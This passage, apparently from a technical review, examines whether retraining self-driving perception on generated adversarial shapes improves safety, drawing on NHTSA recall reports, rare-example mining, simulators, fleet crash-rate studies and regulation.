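SparseDrive's recall of the threatening vehicle rose slightly after fine-tuning, from 93.5% to 96.7%, although its detection layers were unchanged. The retrained planner probably steered and braked differently, which gave the cameras different views. A higher recall score in a closed-loop test therefore does not necessarily mean that the detector has improved.

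### What carries over to unusual shapes

The collision counts cannot be used to predict the effect of retraining on generated shapes. Even a planner that has learned to swerve around cut-ins cannot respond to a vehicle that the detector misses, unless the planner has also learned to slow down when the scene is uncertain.

The training methods are more likely to transfer. Tu and colleagues updated their rooftop objects as the detector trained, much as *CAT* does with traffic. Developers could also adapt the requirement that each scenario have a safe way out, by keeping only vehicles that return enough LiDAR points to be recognisable while the car can still stop.

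No published study appears to have retrained a detector on generated shapes and then counted near misses in closed-loop driving. Such a study would be the most important evidence that retraining closes safety gaps, and people often assume it exists. SHIFT3D's fine-tuning pilot measured only detection scores, Waabi's closed-loop experiment did no retraining, and the studies that count collisions after retraining change only how vehicles move.

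The software for such a study largely exists. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) connects attacks on LiDAR data to CARLA and to standard interfaces for driving software, although it demonstrates the attacks on a 3D detector and does not measure driving. A team could run two versions of the same car that differ only in whether the detector was retrained on hard shapes or on unaltered inserted vehicles, and test both on new shapes.

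The scenarios would have to combine unusual shapes with dangerous situations. An oddly shaped vehicle that keeps pace with highway traffic is unlikely to cause a near miss, however poorly the detector performs on it. Tests with the same vehicle stopped in the lane, or pulling out 30 metres ahead, would show whether earlier detection leads to earlier braking.

Near misses are also rarer than missed frames, so the study would need many drives. If TTC fell below 1.5 seconds in 5% of drives with one detector and 3% with the other, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 1,500 drives for each detector, or somewhat fewer if both were tested on exactly the same scenes. At roughly 0.2 GPU-hours per drive, the rate in Waabi's experiment, the comparison would take about 600 GPU-hours. It should also include ordinary traffic, because a retrained detector that draws more false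 boxes could make the car brake for nothing and cause near misses with the vehicles behind it.

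## Evidence from the road: real rare objects, crashes and recalls

No company appears to have published crash figures for the same fleet with and without retraining on generated objects, but deployed cars do show which failures happen in real traffic. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving software has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as a recall, even if a software update fixes it. These reports describe, often in a sentence or two, what the software perceived and what the car did next.

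### Six failures and their causes

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, but the software kept predicting the bus's motion from the front section, on the assumption that the rear would follow. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late. Cruise updated all 300 vehicles two days after the crash.

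Waymo had a similar problem in Phoenix that December. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car hit it several minutes later. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also attributed a 2025 crash in Las Vegas to a prediction error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes it as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another car's behaviour at speeds above 40 mph.

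SHIFT3D, which Cruise researchers published in the year of the bus crash, would have found little here, because it looks for low detection scores and the software had detected the bus. It can turn a car to any heading, but only in a single scan, where nothing moves. To expose these failures, a program would have to vary shape and motion together, including vehicles with jointed sections and vehicles that travel in a different direction from the one they face. Waabi's closed-loop search does take prediction errors into account, but it uses only single rigid vehicles.

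The utility pole that a Waymo car hit in a Phoenix alley in May 2024 is a case of misjudgement. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
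- No other object nearby made the car keep its distance.

Waymo does not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A shape search could target this score instead of the detection score, varying a pole's width and height until the software treats the pole as harmless.

Waymo's collisions with gates and chains are harder to classify. There were 16 between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them either to how the software detected the object or to how it responded, but does not say how many had each cause.

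Thin barriers are a promising target for generated shapes, but SHIFT3D's settings would exclude them. At 20 metres, rows of laser beams spaced at 0.1 degrees are 3.5 centimetres apart, so a taut chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two rows and return no points. At 15 metres, a single row that hits a chain 4 metres wide, with beams 0.2 degrees apart along the row, returns about 76 points, but SHIFT3D requires 300. Its beam tracing uses test points 10 centimetres apart, so it would also miss a chain this thin about four times in five.

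The clearest detection failure involved a person on the ground. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox vehicle that is stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second may lose track of a person lying in certain spots beside it.

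A search over body poses could have exposed this if it had placed people directly beside the car and reproduced the blind spots of that car's sensors. SHIFT3D's test placed nothing closer than 15 metres. Zoox could also have found the problem by placing a dummy beside a parked robotaxi.

The largest of the six recalls covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways. In May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Reshaping one cone would not test this, because the software has to recognise that a row of cones marks a closed lane.

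| Failure | Vehicles recalled | Cause | Could generated shapes have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | 300 | Detected, motion mispredicted | Only with a jointed vehicle in a moving scene |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | 444 | Detected, motion mispredicted | Only if heading and motion vary separately |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | 672 | Detected, misjudged | Possibly, with the damage score as the target |
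| Waymo, gates and chains, 2022–2024 | 1,212 | Not detected, or misjudged | Probably, with thin shapes and finer beam tracing |
| Zoox, person on the ground, 2025 | 270 | Not detected | Yes, with body poses right beside the car |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | 3,871 | Not recognised, misjudged, or both | No |

A shape search also could not have found the problems behind two other 2026 recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a Waymo car, on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because their software may not detect heavy smoke, and one of them had driven into the scene of a fire, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Failing to detect smoke is a perception problem, but smoke has no solid surface for a shape search to change.

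These cases can't show how common each cause is. The companies write the descriptions themselves, and Waymo left the cause field blank in its 2024 and 2025 reports on the pickup, the pole and the gates. Recalls also probably understate missed detections, because a car that misses an object but happens to pass beside it leaves no crash to investigate. Still, the pattern agrees with the simulated crashes that Seyam and colleagues examined, in which the software had nearly always detected the other vehicle.

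### Objects that disappear from view

In several of these failures, the software had detected the relevant object and then lost sight of it. The rear of the bus hid the front, and the Zoox vehicle stopped tracking the person beside it. A November 2026 Waymo recall followed the same kind of collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

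A search that edits one scan at a time can't test the software's memory. It would have to generate a sequence in which an object appears, goes out of sight and matters again a few seconds later. It could then vary things such as when the object disappears and for how long.

Sometimes the object is hidden from view at first. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. More training examples would not enable a detector to find a child behind a solid vehicle. It is more useful to ask how fast the car was going before the child appeared, particularly since other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

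### Fixes that did not hold

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a company's announcement of a fix is weak evidence that the problem is solved. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and said it had repaired them by 17 November 2025. By 5 December, the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 illegal passes. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, a district spokesperson said the 20th citation came after Waymo had announced the repair.

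In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The construction-zone problem also returned in some form. Waymo finished updating its cars in June 2026 and resumed freeway driving, but in November California barred its cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then filed another recall, this time over closed freeway lanes, before it had finished a remedy.

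These are mostly failures of judgement, but the same caution applies to a retrained detector, since an update can handle every recorded incident correctly and still fail on a variation of one.

### Finding rare objects in driving logs

Developers can find gaps in a detector's training by searching existing recordings for objects unlike those the detector has learned from, without waiting for a failure or inventing objects. Jiang and colleagues at Waymo developed this method, called rare-example mining.

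They first train a detector on a small set of fully labelled recordings, then run it on a large unlabelled set. For each box the detector draws, they take the matching patch of its internal top-down map and condense it into a short list of numbers, x. Objects that look alike to the detector get similar numbers. A second network, called a normalizing flow, then learns how common each region of this feature space is. It does so by learning a reversible function f that turns x into a point z, such that the z values of all the objects together follow a bell curve. The probability density of x is then

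log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|,  where z = f(x)

The first term is low when z lies far from the centre of the bell curve. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The rareness score is

r = −log p(x)

If there is only one feature and f leaves it unchanged, the second term is zero. An object at the centre then has a rareness of 0.92, and one three standard deviations away has 5.42, which means objects like it are about 90 times less common.

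The program ranks the objects by rareness and sends the rarest to human labellers first, until the budget runs out. The labellers mark each object's whole track, meaning every frame in which it appears, because labelling tools make this cheaper than marking separate frames. An automatic labeller marks the rest, and the detector retrains on the combined data.

A second version of the method uses disagreement. Jiang and colleagues train five copies of a detector from different random starting weights and calculate the variance of their scores for each object:

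v = (1/5) Σ_j (s_j − s̄)²

Here s_j is the score from copy j, or 0 if that copy misses the object, and s̄ is the mean score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 give a variance of 0.14, while five nearly equal scores give a variance close to 0. Scores also vary for objects that are merely hard to see, so the program excludes any object that has 200 or fewer LiDAR points or is 50 metres or more away.

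In a test using real vehicles, the detector's average precision on large vehicles was 0.436 when people labelled only part of the data and the rest was labelled automatically, compared with 0.602 when people labelled all of it. Choosing a further 3% of the data by rareness improved detection of rare objects by 31%. If that percentage is relative to the 0.436, precision rose to about 0.57, which closes about four fifths of the gap.

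This is stronger evidence about real rare objects than the shape studies provide, with the partial exception of 3D-VField's gains on Waymo recordings. But mining only makes up for missing labels. Even with every label, the detector remained far worse on large vehicles than on ordinary ones, and mining can improve on that result only if the company records more large vehicles.

Mining also misses objects that the detector never finds, because the flow model gives a rareness score only to objects that already have a box. In the version with five detectors, an object that all five miss has a variance of zero, so the program treats it as ordinary. Labelling whole tracks reduces the problem, because one detection is enough to get the object labelled in all the frames where the detector missed it. But a chain across a driveway might never be detected, and even if it were, the filter on LiDAR points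 would often discard it.

By contrast, a program that generates objects has a record of exactly where it put each one, which makes complete misses detectable. But it can only produce shapes within the range of its model, and it gives no estimate of how often they occur. Using generated cars as search queries, as in SHIFT3D's retrieval step, would combine the two approaches.

No published study seems to have compared both on real rare objects at the same budget. Such a comparison should also include the cheaper method of Ahmed and colleagues, who only changed how often existing scenes appeared in the detector's training.

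### What companies say they do now

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. It was trained further to produce LiDAR data for Waymo's own sensors along with camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Examples in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* include an elephant, a tornado and snow on a tropical road. The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

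The Decoder points out that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. Without them, nobody outside the company can judge whether the generated LiDAR is accurate, and there may be no real scan of an elephant on a road to compare it with. Waymo could test unusual objects that its cars have recorded, such as trailers or roof cargo, by generating the same object at the same distance and comparing the number of points, their positions and the detector's score with those from the real scan.

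The examples also differ from the results of a search like SHIFT3D's, which looks for shapes that the detector fails on. An engineer picks an elephant because it is unusual, but an elephant returns many LiDAR points and may be easy to detect as an obstacle, even if the software has no class for it. Waymo may well run adversarial searches in its simulator, but the announcement does not describe any.

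Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to find poor driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles, so that its engineers can concentrate on the most complicated cases. Missed objects are particularly hard for such a tool to catch, because a car that passes close to something it hasn't detected may drive smoothly. The Critic can flag the event only if it detects the object that the car missed, perhaps by using later frames or a model too large to run in the car.

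Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, introduced two tools in 2026 that together are more relevant to generated shapes. CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026) gives the company's account in Chinese. The first tool, Meteor, searches millions of hours of driving for recurring failures and deliberately skips events that are unlikely to happen again. In the published example, the software had failed to detect a hazard on the road. Meteor generated the hypothesis that the model gives too little weight to obstacles that are low, small or similar in appearance to the road surface, especially at a distance. It then wrote a search query, retrieved similar scenes and tested whether the software failed in those too. If the pattern is confirmed, Meteor selects training examples from the archive.

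Real examples of a confirmed failure are often scarce, so the second tool, Genario, builds synthetic ones. It recreates the scene and varies the obstacle's shape, size and position, along with the road layout, lighting and weather.

This procedure starts from a real failure, so it avoids one of the main doubts about SHIFT3D's cars, which is whether anything like them is on the road. It also gives engineers a named cause to test. However, a car has to encounter the failure first, and the software has to recognise it as one. Mobileye also gives no measured results, so it is unclear how much either tool improves detection, or whether the synthetic scenes add anything to the real ones that Meteor retrieves.

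### Fleet crash rates

The best independent evidence on crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years.

The researchers' main difficulty was that self-driving companies and human drivers report different crashes. Until 2025, a self-driving company had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people report only about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo car, over about 50 million miles.

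| Type of crash or city | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being rear-ended | 40% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |

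With 64 crashes, chance alone could put the overall reduction anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgements about which crashes people would report add to the uncertainty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two other limits. Waymo did not drive on freeways without a human driver during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Robotaxis also often travel empty, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving better.

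Other studies found reductions of similar size. Waymo reported 79% fewer injury crashes in its own analysis of 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with newer cars that had modern driver assistance. These studies cover some of the same miles, and even the IIHS relied on Waymo for its mileage.

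None of these studies can isolate the effect of a particular training method. They compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, and the difference reflects the sensors, the maps, the planner, the choice of streets and the absence of drunk or sleeping drivers. The software also changed many times during each study.

Testing a retrained detector on the road would require two versions of the fleet that differ only in the detector. Waymo had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. To detect a 10% reduction in that rate with 80% probability, each version would have to drive about 1.2 billion miles, almost seven times the 170.7 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by December 2025. If undetected unusual objects cause 2% of crashes, even a detector that never missed one could reduce the rate by only 2%, and each version would have to drive about 30 billion miles to detect that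 reduction.

Studies of police-reportable crashes may also count few of these incidents, because the Zoox vehicle never touched the rider on the ground and none of Waymo's collisions with gates and chains hurt anyone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it needs no mileage data and can cover every company that files reports. This comparison could show that a fleet is unusually prone to one type of crash. But the share of crashes with odd objects can fall because another type has become more common, so a smaller share does not prove an improvement.

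A company could get an answer much sooner by running the old and new detectors on the same recordings of its own drives and counting the real objects near the car's path that each one fails to detect. It could then simulate how many of those failures would have led to a near miss, measured, for example, by time to collision. Waymo and Mobileye both have the data to do this.

### What regulators ask of simulated tests

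American rules for self-driving cars have so far dealt mainly with what happens after an incident. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. A recall report must describe the defect and the remedy. Zoox says in NHTSA's report on the fallen rider that it tested its update in simulation and with real vehicles before release, but the report doesn't include results from either or describe how well the simulation matched the vehicle's sensors.

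This may change. In July 2026, the top US auto safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Later that month, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to an opinion piece in Streetsblog USA. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* describes these as requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road. While they are being developed, no federal performance standard specifies how accurate a simulated test must be, or whether success on generated objects counts as evidence of safety.

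The European Union has gone further on this point. Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, accepts simulated tests if the manufacturer also shows that the simulator is credible, partly by comparing its results with physical tests. For a generated pedestrian, that would mean showing that the simulated scan resembles what the car's own sensor records from a real person in the same pose. CARLA's default sensor settings would be a poor start because they put so few points on the pedestrian that Degenstein and colleagues measured.

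The opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that the American standards should also cover situations a car doesn't normally encounter. Manufacturers would have to identify such situations in advance and demonstrate what the car does when its confidence drops. Generated objects could serve as test cases for such a rule, and a car could pass by slowing down for something it can't identify. But the rule would not help with an object that the sensors record and the software ignores without a drop in confidence, which is the kind of object a search like SHIFT3D is meant to produce.
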